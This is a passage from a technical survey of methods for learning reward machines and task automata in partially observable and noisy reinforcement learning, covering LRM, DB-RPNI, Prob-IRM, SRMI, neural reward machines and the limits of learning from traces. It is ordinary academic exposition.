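In the cookie task, the agent sees only the room it is in. The button is in the yellow room, and the cookie appears in the red or the blue room. One of the observables is "ate a cookie", so a machine with a single state predicts every reward correctly: 1 when this observable is true and 0 otherwise. But with only one state, the machine can't record that the agent has already found the red room empty, which the agent needs to know to go to the blue room next.

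Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues considered three possible goals for the learner in *Learning Reward Machines for Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning*. The first is the smallest machine that predicts the rewards, which fails for this reason. The second is the machine that lets an agent earn the most reward. For the cookie task, this machine has three states, in which the agent goes to the button, then to the blue room, then to the red room if the blue one was empty. Finding this machine would require training an agent for every candidate, which takes too much computation. They therefore chose the third goal, the machine that best predicts what the agent will observe next.

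A machine is perfect if its state, together with the agent's current observation and action, predicts the next observation and reward just as well as the entire history would. If a machine is perfect, an optimal policy that uses only the current observation and the machine's state is also optimal for the original task. The four-state machine for the cookie task, which tracks whether there is a cookie and what the agent knows about its location, is perfect.

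### LRM's objective and search

LRM (learned reward machines) doesn't predict the agent's views directly, because these may be images. It predicts which observation, in the sense of a set of true observables, can come next. Let N(u, O) be the set of observations that followed observation O in the recorded traces while the machine was in state u. LRM looks for the machine that minimises

Σ log |N(u, O)|

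where the sum runs over all steps of all traces. The cost of a step is low if few different observations can follow.

Suppose the agent is in the hallway, which connects the three rooms, and repeated observations are merged. A one-state machine must allow five possible next observations: the yellow room, the red room with or without a cookie, and the blue room with or without a cookie. The penalty is log 5, or about 1.61. If the machine state records that the cookie is in the blue room, only three remain possible (the yellow room, the red room without a cookie and the blue room with one), and the penalty falls to log 3, or about 1.10.

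Extra states can only lower this cost on the recorded traces, so the user has to set a maximum number of states, which was ten in the experiments. LRM then looks for a good machine by Tabu search:

1. Start with a random machine.
2. Compute the cost of every machine that differs from it in exactly one transition.
3. Move to the cheapest of these that the search has not used before, even if it is worse than the current one.
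4. After 100 steps, return the best machine found.

Banning machines already used keeps the search from getting stuck around a mediocre solution. LRM then sets each transition's reward to the average reward observed for it.

LRM learns its first machine after 200,000 random steps, and then the agent starts training. If the agent encounters an observation that is not in N(u, O), LRM adds the trace and searches again. It replaces the machine only if the new one has a lower objective value, and the agent then relearns its policy from scratch.

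Toro Icarte and colleagues tested LRM on the cookie task and two others. In one, a symbol and an arrow in one room indicate which symbol the agent should visit elsewhere. In the other, the agent needs two keys to reach the coffee but can carry only one at a time. The baselines were four deep reinforcement learning methods, three with recurrent neural networks as memory and one with the last ten views as input. All four also received the observables. LRM came close to the optimal reward in the cookie and symbol tasks, while the baselines made little progress in any of the three. The comparison favored the baselines because it used their best run at each point but the median of LRM's 30 runs. They report the same advantage for LRM in the later journal version.

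Learning a machine from a million steps took less than 2.5 minutes, but used 62 parallel workers. Each search step becomes slower as the number of observables grows, because the number of neighbouring machines grows with it.

With unlimited data, a perfect machine always minimises LRM's objective, but other machines may minimise it too. Toro Icarte and colleagues give an example in which a force usually pulls the agent down when it tries to move up, and a button switches the force off. A perfect machine has to record whether the force is on. But the button changes only how likely each observation is, not which observations are possible, so recording whether the force is on doesn't make any N(u, O) smaller, and LRM may leave it out.

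LRM's machine is also less useful than ISA's as a description of the task, because its states record whatever helps prediction, including facts about the environment unrelated to success. *Symbolic Task Inference in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hasanbeig, Jeppu et al., 2024) describes DeepSynth, another method that builds a compact automaton from exploration traces.

### Separate machines for rewards and transitions

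Wu, Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Inferring Reward Machines and Transition Machines from Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, separate the memory needed to predict rewards from the memory needed to predict transitions. In their example, the agent has to fetch a key, use it to enter a locked room with a toilet, and then sit on a sofa in another room. The agent observes only which area it is in. The smallest reward machine has two states, one for before the agent reaches the toilet and one for after. It doesn't track the key, because the agent can't reach the toilet without it.

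ISA would have the same problem. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues assume that the agent's view and the history of observations together predict what happens next, which holds here because the history includes the key. But the smallest automaton that fits the traces would not keep track of the key.

Wu and colleagues therefore learn a second automaton, a transition machine, which outputs the area the agent will see next. In the key example, this machine needs two states because "up" from the corridor leads to the locked room if the agent has the key and leaves it in the corridor otherwise. The agent then learns a policy over its current area and the states of both machines.

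Their algorithm, DB-RPNI, learns both machines by state merging. The tree branches only on high-level events such as "key acquired". At each tree state, the algorithm records what followed each combination of area and action, which is either a reward or the next area. Two states can merge unless the same combination had different results. Three additional steps make this practical:

- Before the search, the algorithm removes combinations of area and action that always have the same result, because they cannot distinguish any states.
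- It also removes events that the user knows never change the machine's state, much as ISA deletes empty observations.
- It learns the transition machine first and adds its state to the agent's view before learning the reward machine. The reward machine then doesn't have to account for locked doors.

DB-RPNI returns the smallest correct machine if the traces visit every state, use every transition and distinguish every pair of states. Wu and colleagues compared its speed with the speeds of two other methods, one based on integer programming and one on hidden Markov models.

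| Grid | DB-RPNI | Integer programming | Hidden Markov model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3, three phases | 1.3 s | 5.3 s | 104 s |
| 4 × 4, four phases | 3.9 s | about 5,500 s | over 6,000 s |
| 5 × 5, five phases | 56.1 s | timed out | timed out |

On a 25 by 25 grid, DB-RPNI took about 7 minutes with 1,000 traces and 70 minutes with 10,000. It found a transition machine with seven states and a reward machine with two, and an agent that used both learned the optimal policy. When Wu and colleagues left the transition machine's state out of the agent's observations, the reward machine grew from 2 states to 15 with 10,000 traces and to 218 with 1,000. When they kept the events that never change the state, the algorithm had not finished after 48 hours with 1,000 traces.

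These figures don't show how DB-RPNI compares with ISA or LRM. Wu and colleagues left LRM out because its running time and quality depend on how the user sets up the local search. DB-RPNI requires a deterministic environment, so unlike JIRP and AFRAI-RL, it could not handle the slips in the office grid.

### The methods side by side

| Method | Input | Guarantee | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
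| ISA | Traces marked goal, dead-end or incomplete | Fewest states for the given edge limit | Minutes to hours for seven or eight states | A single pair of conflicting traces leaves no solution |
| JIRP with SAT | Observations with rewards | Fewest states; optimal policy in the limit if episodes are extremely long | Exponential in the worst case | May leave out memory that the agent needs |
| RPNI and EDSM | Observations with rewards, or accepted and rejected sequences | Fits all traces, but may be larger than necessary | Polynomial | One early wrong merge can spoil the result |
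| L* with an agent | Answers to chosen sequences | Fewest states if every answer is right | Few queries, but each may take hundreds of episodes | The agent cannot reproduce some sequences |
| L* variant with "don't care" | Yes, no or "don't care" | Fewest states that agree with the yes and no answers | Exponential in the worst case | Untested with a reinforcement learning agent |
| LRM | Observation traces and a maximum size | A perfect machine has the lowest cost, given unlimited data | Under 2.5 minutes on 62 workers | Misses events that change only probabilities |
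| DB-RPNI | Areas, actions, events and rewards | Smallest correct machines if the traces are complete enough | Polynomial; seconds to about an hour | Deterministic environments only |

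## Noisy labels, noisy rewards and missing labels

A single wrong label can make ISA learn a wrong automaton. Suppose ISA has learned "coffee, then office" from the goal trace ⟨{coffee}, {office}⟩ and the incomplete traces ⟨{coffee}⟩ and ⟨{office}⟩. In the next episode, the agent visits D, then a faulty detector reports coffee on a blank cell, and then the agent walks into the office. The automaton enters uA, but the task continues, so ISA stores the incomplete trace ⟨{D}, {coffee}, {office}⟩.

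No acyclic automaton with two non-terminal states fits all four traces, so ISA adds a third state, which the automaton enters at D and never leaves. An agent that passes D before it has coffee can no longer earn any reward from the automaton. Later, the agent passes D, picks up real coffee and delivers it, which gives the goal trace ⟨{D}, {coffee}, {office}⟩. The same trace now counts as both goal and incomplete, so no automaton of any size fits.

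### Turning unreliable labels into weighted examples

*Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (Parać, Nodari and colleagues, 2024) introduced Prob-IRM, which lets the learner leave an example unexplained for a penalty. The first version stored Q-values in tables, so it worked only in environments with discrete states. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* replaces the tables with a neural network and changes how Prob-IRM collects examples. The description below follows this newer version.

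For each observable, a detector reports at every step whether it is present. Bayes' rule turns the report into a probability. Take a detector that is right 99% of the time, both on cells with coffee and on cells without. Two of the 108 cells have coffee, so after a report of coffee the probability that it is real is

(0.99 × 2/108) / (0.99 × 2/108 + 0.01 × 106/108) ≈ 0.65

About a third of the reports are false because the grid has so many blank cells where the detector can make a mistake. The experiments measure noise by sensor confidence, the probability that a report is true. On this grid, a confidence of 0.8 requires a detector that is right about 99.5% of the time. Such a detector rarely misses coffee, so nearly all its errors are false reports.

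Prob-IRM turns each episode into examples as follows:

1. It samples ten possible traces. At each step, each observable is true with the probability just computed.
2. It compresses the sampled traces and merges duplicates into one example with a count.
3. It adds the beginnings of goal and dead-end traces as incomplete examples.
4. It gives each example a penalty, which the learner pays if the automaton misclassifies that example.

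If an agent delivers coffee and the coffee report has a probability of 0.8, about eight of the ten samples are ⟨{coffee}, {office}⟩ and two are ⟨{office}⟩. Both traces become goal examples, but the correct one has four times the weight of the other.

The penalty is (k + 0.25m) / n, where k is the number of copies sampled from episodes, m is the number generated from the existing machine, and n is the number of examples of the same kind (goal, dead-end or incomplete). Prob-IRM then scales the penalties to a fixed total, 3,200 in most experiments. Dividing by n keeps the many early failures from outweighing the few successes. Without this division, the first machines for Coffee captured only the need to avoid decorations.

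ILASP minimises the length of the rules plus the penalties of all the examples it leaves unexplained. In the D example, the extra state needs an edge labelled D ∧ ¬coffee. If an edge adds 2 to the total and each literal adds 1, the state adds 4. If the mislabelled trace has a penalty of 3, leaving it unexplained gives a lower total, so ILASP keeps "coffee, then office". If the error keeps recurring, the penalties can still add up to enough to change the machine.

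### Examples from the existing machine

A trained agent mostly repeats the route it knows, so its new traces contain little information about alternative routes or failures. This is not a problem for ISA, which must fit every stored trace, however rare. In Prob-IRM, however, a rare but correct trace can lose so much relative weight that the learner drops it.

Prob-IRM therefore also generates examples from the current machine. It lists every path to uA or uR, takes every subsequence of the formulas on each path, and writes each subsequence as a trace with as few true observables as possible. The current machine determines whether the trace is goal, dead-end or incomplete. In the version of VisitABCD where locations can share a cell, one path is "A and B together, then C, then D". One of its seven subsequences, "A and B together, then C", gives the incomplete trace ⟨{A, B}, {C}⟩.

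This made learning much faster on RGBC, the WaterWorld task with four colours, at a confidence of 0.8. The risk is that a mistake in the old machine produces examples that support the same mistake. The factor of 0.25 in the penalty limits the influence of these examples.

### Acting on a belief over automaton states

With unreliable labels, the agent cannot be sure which state the machine should be in. It keeps a belief b, which gives each state a probability, and updates it after every step:

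b′(u′) = Σ P(O) b(u)

The sum covers every state u and observation O for which δ(u, O) = u′. If the agent is almost certain that it is in u0 and receives a coffee report that is 65% reliable, its belief becomes about 0.35 for u0 and 0.65 for u1. The policy network takes this belief and the agent's view of the environment as input.

The reward is the increase in the belief in uA minus the increase in the belief in uR, so failure now carries a penalty of up to 1. Reward shaping works as before, except that the potential is averaged over the states, weighted by the belief. Prob-IRM still assumes that the environment correctly signals whether the task has ended and whether it succeeded.

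The update treats every report as new evidence. If the agent stays on the same cell and receives the same coffee report twice more, its belief in u1 rises from 0.65 to 0.88 and then 0.96, although it has learned nothing new. *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) addresses this overcounting with a recurrent network that estimates the machine's state, but training it requires correct labels. Overcounting had little visible effect in Prob-IRM's experiments.

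### How much noise Prob-IRM can handle

The main experiments in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* added noise only to the detector for the first event the task requires or, in CoffeeMail, to both the coffee and mail detectors. They used confidences of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8. The recurrent network in the table had no automaton and received the detector's probabilities directly.

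| Task | Prob-IRM | ISA with noise | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | solved at all levels | much worse than without noise | never succeeded consistently |
| CoffeeMail | solved at all levels | worse than on Coffee | failed |
| VisitABCD | solved at 1.0 and 0.9, worse at 0.8 | did not converge | failed |
| RGB | solved at all levels | much worse than without noise | much slower |
| RG-B | solved at all levels | worse than without noise | slower, but solved |
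| RGBC | solved at all levels | failed, as it did without noise | no progress |

Agents with a correct handcrafted machine did about as well as Prob-IRM and usually learned faster, because they did not have to find the machine first. On VisitABCD at 0.8, one difficult set of grids out of five caused most of Prob-IRM's losses. The batch schedule had already made RGBC too hard for ISA, so its failure on that task is not evidence about the effect of noise.

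When the coffee, office and decoration detectors were all noisy, Prob-IRM did better on Coffee than the handcrafted machine. The handcrafted machine has a direct edge from u0 to uA for coffee in the office. At every step there is a small probability that both are present, so the belief in uA slowly grows and can end the episode before the agent has delivered anything. This belief grew more slowly in the learned machine. A machine can therefore be better for training under noise even if it describes the task less accurately.

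Longer tasks are harder because their goal traces are less likely to be free of errors. With a confidence of 0.8, agents learned to visit up to three locations in order, did worse with four and mostly failed with five. Noisy labels also make the search take longer. On VisitABCD, ILASP used 0.2% of the total running time with perfect labels, but 27% on average at a confidence of 0.8 and 75% in the worst run.

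A simpler alternative is to treat every event as real if its reported probability is above a fixed threshold. On the Coffee task at a confidence of 0.8, this worked well with a threshold of 0.7. With a threshold of 0.9, no report ever counted, so the learner had no events to learn from. The user would have to know the noise level to choose a threshold safely.

Another test replaced the simulated detectors, which are less messy than real ones, with linear classifiers trained on 1,000 random episodes. Their average F1 score (1 means no false or missed reports) was 0.94 for coffee but only 0.72 for the office and 0.59 for decorations. Prob-IRM ended slightly behind the handcrafted machine, and both fell well short of the best performance. Here, better detectors would probably help more than a better automaton learner.

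PI-GLS (Probabilistic Induction with Genetic Local Search), by Zhu and colleagues, also samples traces from uncertain labels and rewards the agent according to its belief. It adds an evolutionary search that refines the machine's structure. Zhu and colleagues report that PI-GLS matches hand-designed machines even under severe noise.

### When the same events earn different rewards

Labels can be correct while the rewards vary. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (Corazza, Gavran and Neider, 2022) uses a mining task in which the agent must find equipment, collect gold or platinum and bring it to a market. The price depends on the purity of the ore and the state of the market, neither of which is an observable. The sequence "equipment, platinum, market" might therefore give a reward of 0.95 in one episode and 1.02 in another.

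An ordinary reward machine outputs a fixed number for each transition, so it cannot reproduce both rewards. The learner can sometimes avoid the contradiction by adding states. For example, if the agent passed the equipment twice in the second episode, a larger machine can give one reward for passing it once and another for passing it twice, but it then treats random price changes as rules of the task.

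In a stochastic reward machine, each transition outputs a probability distribution instead of a number. Two such machines lead to the same optimal policy if their distributions have the same averages, so the learner only needs to find the averages.

One way to estimate the mean rewards is to sample them repeatedly. When an episode contradicts the current machine, the agent repeats the same sequence of events until it has collected enough rewards. The learner averages these rewards and merges averages that are close together. Each sequence then has one reward per step, so an exact learner such as JIRP can use the result. This method is difficult because the agent has to reproduce the sequence, much as it does when answering L*'s membership queries.

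Corazza and colleagues propose stochastic reward machine inference (SRMI), which needs no replays. The user supplies a bound ε on how far a reward can lie from its average. A solver looks for the smallest machine in which every transition has an output o that satisfies |o − r| ≤ ε for every reward r observed there. With ε = 0.1, the rewards 0.95 and 1.02 can share a transition, because any o from 0.92 to 1.05 is within 0.1 of both.

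When a new episode contradicts the machine, SRMI first tries changing only the outputs and searches for a new structure only if that fails. It then sets each output to the midpoint between the smallest and largest rewards observed on that transition, which suits symmetric noise.

SRMI converges to an optimal policy in the limit if the noise never hides a relevant difference in rewards. Suppose one transition's reward is uniformly distributed between 0.1 and 0.2, and another's between 0 and 1. The noise bound must be 0.5 to cover the second range. An output of 0.5 then fits both transitions, so SRMI could merge them even though their average rewards are 0.15 and 0.5.

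Corazza and colleagues ran each method ten times on two tasks. In Harvest, the agent must plant, water, harvest and sell in that order. The labels record every detail of each step, so the same sequence of labels rarely occurs twice.

| Method | Mining | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| SRMI | fastest to reach the optimal policy | learned the optimal policy |
| Repeated sampling | slower, with 20 replays per counterexample | got stuck collecting 5 samples |
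| JIRP | timed out while trying ever larger machines | timed out |

Without noise, all three did equally well, so allowing for noise cost SRMI nothing on these tasks.

*Inferring Probabilistic Reward Machines from Non-Markovian Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning* (Dohmen, Topper and colleagues, 2021) puts the randomness in the machine's transitions instead, so the same event in the same state can lead to different next states. It adapts L* to learn these machines.

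### Building a machine from raw states

Some methods need no labels. *Detecting Hidden Triggers* (Hyde and Santos, 2024) starts from pairs of identical moves that earned different rewards, such as stepping onto the office cell with and without coffee. Something earlier in the episode must explain the difference.

Their method assigns a machine state to the beginning and end of every recorded move. An integer programming solver chooses these states under four constraints:

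- All traces start in the same machine state.
- The state at the end of one move is the state at the beginning of the next.
- The same move from the same machine state always leads to the same next state.
- The same move between the same two machine states always earns the same reward.

The solver minimises the number of hidden triggers, which are the moves that change the machine state. It starts with two states and adds more if no solution exists. In the experiments, Hyde and Santos also prevented the machine from returning to a state it had left.

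The agent learned to perform optimally on all four OfficeWorld tasks. The solver's total time was about 0.1 seconds for delivering coffee, 0.6 for delivering mail, 4,200 for delivering both and 12,000 for visiting A, B, C and D. On the task of delivering both coffee and mail, some runs found only one of the two orders for collecting the items, so the machines averaged 3.2 states instead of four.

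Intermediate rewards make the search much easier because they show where histories diverge. In Breakfastworld, the agent cooks, eats and leaves, and both the penalty for cooking and the reward for eating depend on how often it has cooked. With a reward at each stage, the solver needed 6.2 stored traces and 4.4 seconds on average. When the agent received the total reward only on leaving, the solver needed 22.4 traces and about 1,100 seconds. In a larger version that also involved washing up, the solver took 154 seconds with intermediate rewards, but without them it had not found a stable solution after 100,000 seconds.

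The method requires discrete states and actions and rewards without noise. Hyde and Santos suggest that repeated sampling could help with noisy rewards.

### Learning the event detector with the automaton

When the agent sees images or continuous coordinates, it may never make exactly the same move twice. Dewidar and Umili (2025), in *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines*, train an event detector and an automaton together. The detector is a neural network that takes the agent's view and gives each of a fixed number of symbols a probability pⱼ. Each symbol has a table Tⱼ with the probabilities of moving from any automaton state to any other. The belief over states, written as a row of probabilities q, changes as follows:

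q′ = Σ pⱼ (q Tⱼ)

This resembles Prob-IRM's belief update, except that the transition tables are also unknown. Another table maps q′ to a probability for each possible reward. Every step is differentiable, so gradient descent can adjust the detector and the transition and reward tables until the predicted rewards match the observed ones. A temperature setting pushes the probabilities towards 0 or 1, which makes the model behave more like an ordinary automaton.

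Dewidar and Umili tested agents that saw either their coordinates or a 64 by 64 pixel image. The tasks required visiting items, some of them in a fixed order, and half the task classes also included items to avoid. With five runs per task, the method generally earned more reward than a recurrent network. The gap was largest on tasks with items to avoid, probably because touching one gives an immediate penalty that is easy to learn from. Allowing 30 automaton states instead of 5 made little difference.

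The experiments gave the model the correct number of symbols, which a user facing a new task may not know. They also measured rewards, so they don't show whether the learned automaton describes the intended task.

### Symbols without names

With ISA, a person can read "coffee, then office" because somebody named the observables beforehand. Hyde and Santos argue that their machines are easy to interpret because they are small and symbolic, and they illustrate this with a diagram that has edges for coffee and the office, but their method does not produce those names. A learned edge might read "moving left from cell (4, 6) to cell (3, 6)". A reader needs the map to see that the coffee machine is there, and the edge would be meaningless on another map. If every successful trace also went through the same doorway, passing through it would explain the rewards just as well.

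A neural reward machine is harder to read because even the cells are missing. Its diagram might show "symbol 3, then symbol 1", and with five symbols, all 120 ways of numbering them predict the same rewards. The detector can also use one symbol for several items if they have the same effect in the task. To find out what symbol 3 means, a reader has to collect images that trigger it and look for what they have in common. The name they choose is a guess about the network's behaviour, and a new image may prove it wrong.

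## What traces leave undetermined

ISA's agent can only produce traces that its environment allows. If the environment enforces one of the task's requirements, no trace shows what happens when the agent skips it, and the smallest automaton that fits the traces may leave the requirement out.

### Two automata that are too general

Furelos-Blanco and colleagues show an OfficeWorld grid on which the agent cannot reach the office without passing a coffee machine. Suppose ISA has stored the goal trace ⟨{coffee}, {office}⟩ and the incomplete trace ⟨{coffee}⟩. An automaton with a single edge from u0 to uA, labelled "office", fits both. In the hand-worked example, the learner had to add u1 because of the incomplete trace ⟨{office}⟩. That trace cannot occur on this grid, so ISA never adds u1 and the automaton it learns omits coffee.

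Their other example adds an observable g, which is true when the agent has achieved the task's goal. A delivery now gives the trace ⟨{coffee}, {}, {office, g}⟩, and the learner can return an automaton with a single edge labelled "g". This automaton is consistent with every possible trace, but it is a circular description of the task because it requires only that the task be complete.

Any event that occurs only on success, such as a light that comes on when coffee arrives at the office, has the same effect as g. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues expect overgeneral automata whenever one observable can occur only after another. This is why the smallest reward machine for the locked room with the toilet omitted the key.

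### Harmless here, harmful elsewhere

On the grid where the only route to the office passes through the coffee, the automata for "office" and "coffee, then office" agree on every possible trace. With the "office" automaton, the agent still receives the right rewards and doesn't need to remember the coffee, because it always picks some up on the way. It loses only an intermediate subgoal that could have sped up learning.

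On a grid with a second route, the same automaton rewards the agent for walking straight to the office without carrying anything, an error similar to the one with the mail in the doorway. If ISA is still running, the first such visit gives it a counterexample it can use to correct the automaton, but the error remains if the automaton has been frozen and is the only source of reward.

The automaton for "g" can do harm even in the training environment. It gives the right rewards, but it stays in u0 until the task is over, so it doesn't record whether the agent has coffee. An automaton can therefore classify every possible trace correctly and still have too few states to guide the agent's actions.

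### Learning from positive examples

Furelos-Blanco and colleagues connect overgeneral automata to Angluin's 1980 work on learning a language from positive examples, which are sequences that belong to the language. Gold introduced this setting in the 1960s. The learner receives an endless list in which every member of the language eventually appears, and guesses the language after each example. It identifies the language in the limit if it eventually reaches a correct guess and never changes it.

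A learner whose guess is too narrow eventually sees an example that the guess excludes, and can correct it. If the guess is too broad, every later example fits it, so the learner never detects the error. Angluin identified the condition under which a learner can avoid this error. According to *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (2024), there must be a procedure that lists, for each language L in the collection, a finite set T of its members such that no language in the collection contains T and is a proper subset of L. The set T is called a tell-tale.

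Take a collection of just two languages:

- K contains the sequences in which the agent reaches the office after getting coffee.
- O contains the sequences in which the agent reaches the office, with or without coffee.

Every member of K is also in O. The sequence ⟨{office}⟩ is a tell-tale for O, because K does not contain it. A cautious learner guesses K until it sees ⟨{office}⟩ and then switches to O, so it ends up right whether the target is K or O. ISA starts from O, which needs fewer states. If the target is K, no successful trace can correct ISA, so it needs the incomplete trace ⟨{office}⟩.

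No learner, however cautious, can identify the class of all regular languages, which are those that finite automata can recognise. Any finite set of sequences is itself a regular language, so an infinite regular language has no tell-tale. *Differentially Private Language Generation and Identification in the Limit* (2026) gives this class as an example of one that can't be identified. But ISA's hypothesis space is finite for tasks of bounded size, and Gold showed that a learner can identify any finite collection of languages, as *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) recounts. Angluin's theorem therefore doesn't rule out a better learner for such tasks.

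It also doesn't help in the grid with coffee on the only route. Gold's setting assumes that every member of the target language eventually appears, but ⟨{office}⟩ never appears in that grid under any task. If the real task were only to reach the office, the cautious learner would wrongly keep the coffee requirement. Since the traces are the same, a learner's preference among automata determines which of the two mistakes it makes.

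### Training on many random grids

ISA's main safeguard is to train on many grids, because a requirement then disappears from the learned automaton only if every grid enforces it. If half of all random grids put coffee on the only route to the office, the chance that ten independent grids all do so is 1 in 1,024. More grids don't help with g, which implies success in every grid, or with any other regularity that the program generating the grids always produces.

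Furelos-Blanco and colleagues point out that a designer could choose the grids by hand. Without failures, at most one grid for each path to uA would be enough. They instead placed the marks at random to reduce their own influence on the result, so a useful combination of marks may never come up. They used a single environment in WaterWorld because the moving balls eventually produce every combination.

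The table shows how the number of grids affected learning on the first set, with a limit of 250 steps per episode.

| Task | 10 grids | 50 grids | 100 grids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | 7.0 examples, 0.3 s | 8.7 examples, 0.4 s | 9.6 examples, 0.5 s |
| CoffeeMail | 20.6 examples, 4.2 s | 29.0 examples, 18.9 s | 35.7 examples, 29.1 s |
| VisitABCD | most runs gave no result | 54.9 examples, 163.2 s | 55.2 examples, 230.7 s |

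With only the first 10 grids, where coffee and the office never share a cell, the learner can fit the traces without the direct edge from u0 to uA. On a new grid with coffee in the office, the resulting automaton would move to u1 and give no reward for a completed delivery. By contrast, VisitABCD has only one path to success, and its number of examples stayed the same when the number of grids increased from 50 to 100.

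Even 100 grids don't fully determine a task's automaton. With a second set of 100 grids, which had fewer kinds of shared cells, the final automaton for CoffeeMail was slightly different, and learning it took 29.1 examples instead of 35.7.

These results show that training on varied grids adds missing alternatives to the automaton. They are weaker evidence that varied grids prevent missing requirements, because Furelos-Blanco and colleagues didn't count overgeneral automata and measured rewards on the training grids. On those grids, the automaton for "office" would score as well as the correct one if coffee always lay on the way to the office.

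### Impossible traces as negative examples

A user could supply the missing information by giving ILASP a trace that cannot happen as a negative example, which the automaton must not accept. On the grid where coffee lies on the only route to the office, the trace ⟨{office}⟩ would be enough to restore the coffee requirement.

For the task with g, Furelos-Blanco and colleagues suggest the trace ⟨{g}⟩. It rules out the label "g", but if coffee and the office never share a cell, more negative examples may be necessary:

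1. After ⟨{g}⟩, a single edge labelled "office ∧ g" still fits every trace.
2. Adding ⟨{office, g}⟩ rules out that edge too. The automaton now needs u1, and both "coffee, then office" and "coffee, then g" fit.
3. Adding ⟨{coffee}, {g}⟩ leaves "coffee, then office".

The agent cannot produce any of these three traces, but not having seen a trace doesn't prove that it is impossible. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues suggest learning a model of how the environment responds to actions and exploring better than by occasional random moves. Such a model is least reliable in the parts of the environment that the agent has seldom visited, where a trace that seems impossible is also most likely to be possible. A similar risk arises when methods based on membership queries record "no" for a sequence the agent failed to reproduce.

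Knowing that a trace is impossible also doesn't determine how the automaton should treat it. On the first 10 grids, ⟨{coffee, office}⟩ is impossible, but it should count as a success in any grid where a coffee machine is in the office. A rule that turned every impossible trace into a negative example would therefore exclude the correct Coffee automaton. Someone who knows the intended task has to choose which impossible traces to forbid.

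### What an expert's behaviour reveals

A learner may instead observe an expert who knows the task. *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025) examines how much of a reward machine the expert's behaviour determines. The learner knows the environment and the labels and sees how the expert acts after each history, but doesn't see the rewards or the machine's state.

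The expert maximises its expected return plus a bonus for randomness, so it takes every action with some probability and favours better ones. If its action probabilities in the same cell differ after two histories, the machine must be in different states after those histories. A SAT solver searches for the smallest machine that meets this condition for every such pair. A second step then finds rewards that make the expert's policy optimal.

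If the expert acts the same way after two histories, the learner can't conclude that the machine is in the same state after both. The expert's behaviour therefore determines the machine only up to policy-equivalence. Two machines are policy-equivalent in an environment if their optimal experts act identically after every possible history. For example, adding the same constant to every reward in a task that never ends doesn't change how the expert acts.

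Shehab and colleagues prove that histories of length |S| × u² are long enough to recover a policy-equivalent machine, where |S| is the number of environment states and u is an upper bound on the number of machine states. The argument goes as follows:

1. Run the true machine and a candidate side by side. At any moment, the environment state and the two machine states form one of at most |S| × u² combinations.
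2. A longer history must visit some combination twice. Cutting out the loop between the two visits gives a shorter history that ends in the same combination.
3. If two long histories expose a mistake in the candidate, their shortened versions expose it too.

For the patrol of four rooms on a 4 by 4 grid, the bound is 16 × 4² = 256 steps, but in practice histories of six steps were enough. The solver found six machines, which differed only in the names of the three states after the initial one. When a hallway separated the rooms, the histories had to be nine steps long, because the agent needs longer to reach each stage of the patrol.

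A block-stacking task shows that policy-equivalent machines can differ in whether they distinguish success from failure. The robot must build configuration a and then b without passing through a forbidden configuration d. Success earns a reward of 1 at every later step, while passing through d earns 0.2 once and nothing afterwards. In both final states the robot's actions no longer affect its reward, so the expert acts at random, and its behaviour after "a, then b" looks the same as after "a, then d, then b". The solver found more than 1,000 consistent machines with up to four states. With three, it found only one, up to renaming, which has to use the same state for success and failure. ISA avoids this particular ambiguity because the environment marks its traces as goal or dead-end.

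Policy-equivalence also depends on the environment. On the grid where coffee lies on the only route to the office, machines for "office" and "coffee, then office" give the same rewards for every possible history, so their experts act identically. The method would return the smaller machine, which would be correct under the theorem.

The proof assumes the learner knows the expert's exact action probabilities. The journal version, *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies*, also tests the approach on a continuous robotic arm and on data from real mice.

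### Choosing which histories to query

The 2026 extension by Shehab and colleagues removes the labels, so the solver must also infer which cells share a label. The same bound on history length holds.

For the patrol, all histories of up to nine steps were enough to recover the machine and the grouping of cells, up to renaming. But they produced about 414 million pairs of histories that must lead to different states, which took up nearly 25 gigabytes. Most of these pairs were redundant, because many longer histories leave the machine in a state that shorter ones had already revealed.

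The active version starts with short histories and keeps a sample of the machines that still fit. It then proceeds as follows:

1. Generate pairs of longer histories that end in the same cell.
2. For each pair, count how many sampled machines end in the same state after both histories and how many end in different states.
3. Query the expert's policy on the pairs that split the sample most evenly.
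4. If the expert acts differently after the two histories, add the pair as a constraint and discard every machine that violates it.

A query that splits the candidates evenly can eliminate about half of them at once, but it rules out nothing if the expert would act the same way whichever half contains the correct one.

In the patrol task, 1,152 solutions remained after histories of six steps. With 250 queries at each further length and a sample of 200 machines, the active version narrowed these down to the correct solution and its renamings by length 13 in 96.6% of 30 trials. Random queries still left an average of 378 solutions. The active version stored about 292,000 pairs in 0.15 gigabytes and took 59 minutes on average, while the exhaustive version took about two hours.

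Each query still concerns a history that is possible in the environment, so no query can distinguish two policy-equivalent machines. The algorithm stops early only when all remaining solutions are renamings of one another. Shehab and colleagues suggest also stopping when all remaining solutions are policy-equivalent, but the current version has no test for this.

### When no amount of data can separate two machines

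*Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes* (Murjani and Patel, 2026) gives such a test for a related problem. The learner has a fixed record of past behaviour and two candidate models of the environment, each a finite automaton that predicts the next observation, which may include the reward. The question is whether any amount of data from the policy that produced the record could distinguish the models.

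If two models give the same probability to every history the policy can produce, data from that policy will never be evidence for one over the other. Someone who starts out thinking them equally likely will still think so after a million episodes. Murjani and Patel checked this result in the proof assistant Lean.

Traces can fail to distinguish two models even if the agent visits every state. In one example, an agent in a maze can wait or run. The first model stores a left or right cue and reveals it when the agent runs, but predicts a fair coin flip when the agent waits. The second always predicts a fair coin flip. An agent that always waits can reach both memory states of the first model, but its data never shows whether the environment has any memory. A single run after a cue could distinguish the models, because if the cue was "left" and the run reveals "right", the first model is wrong.

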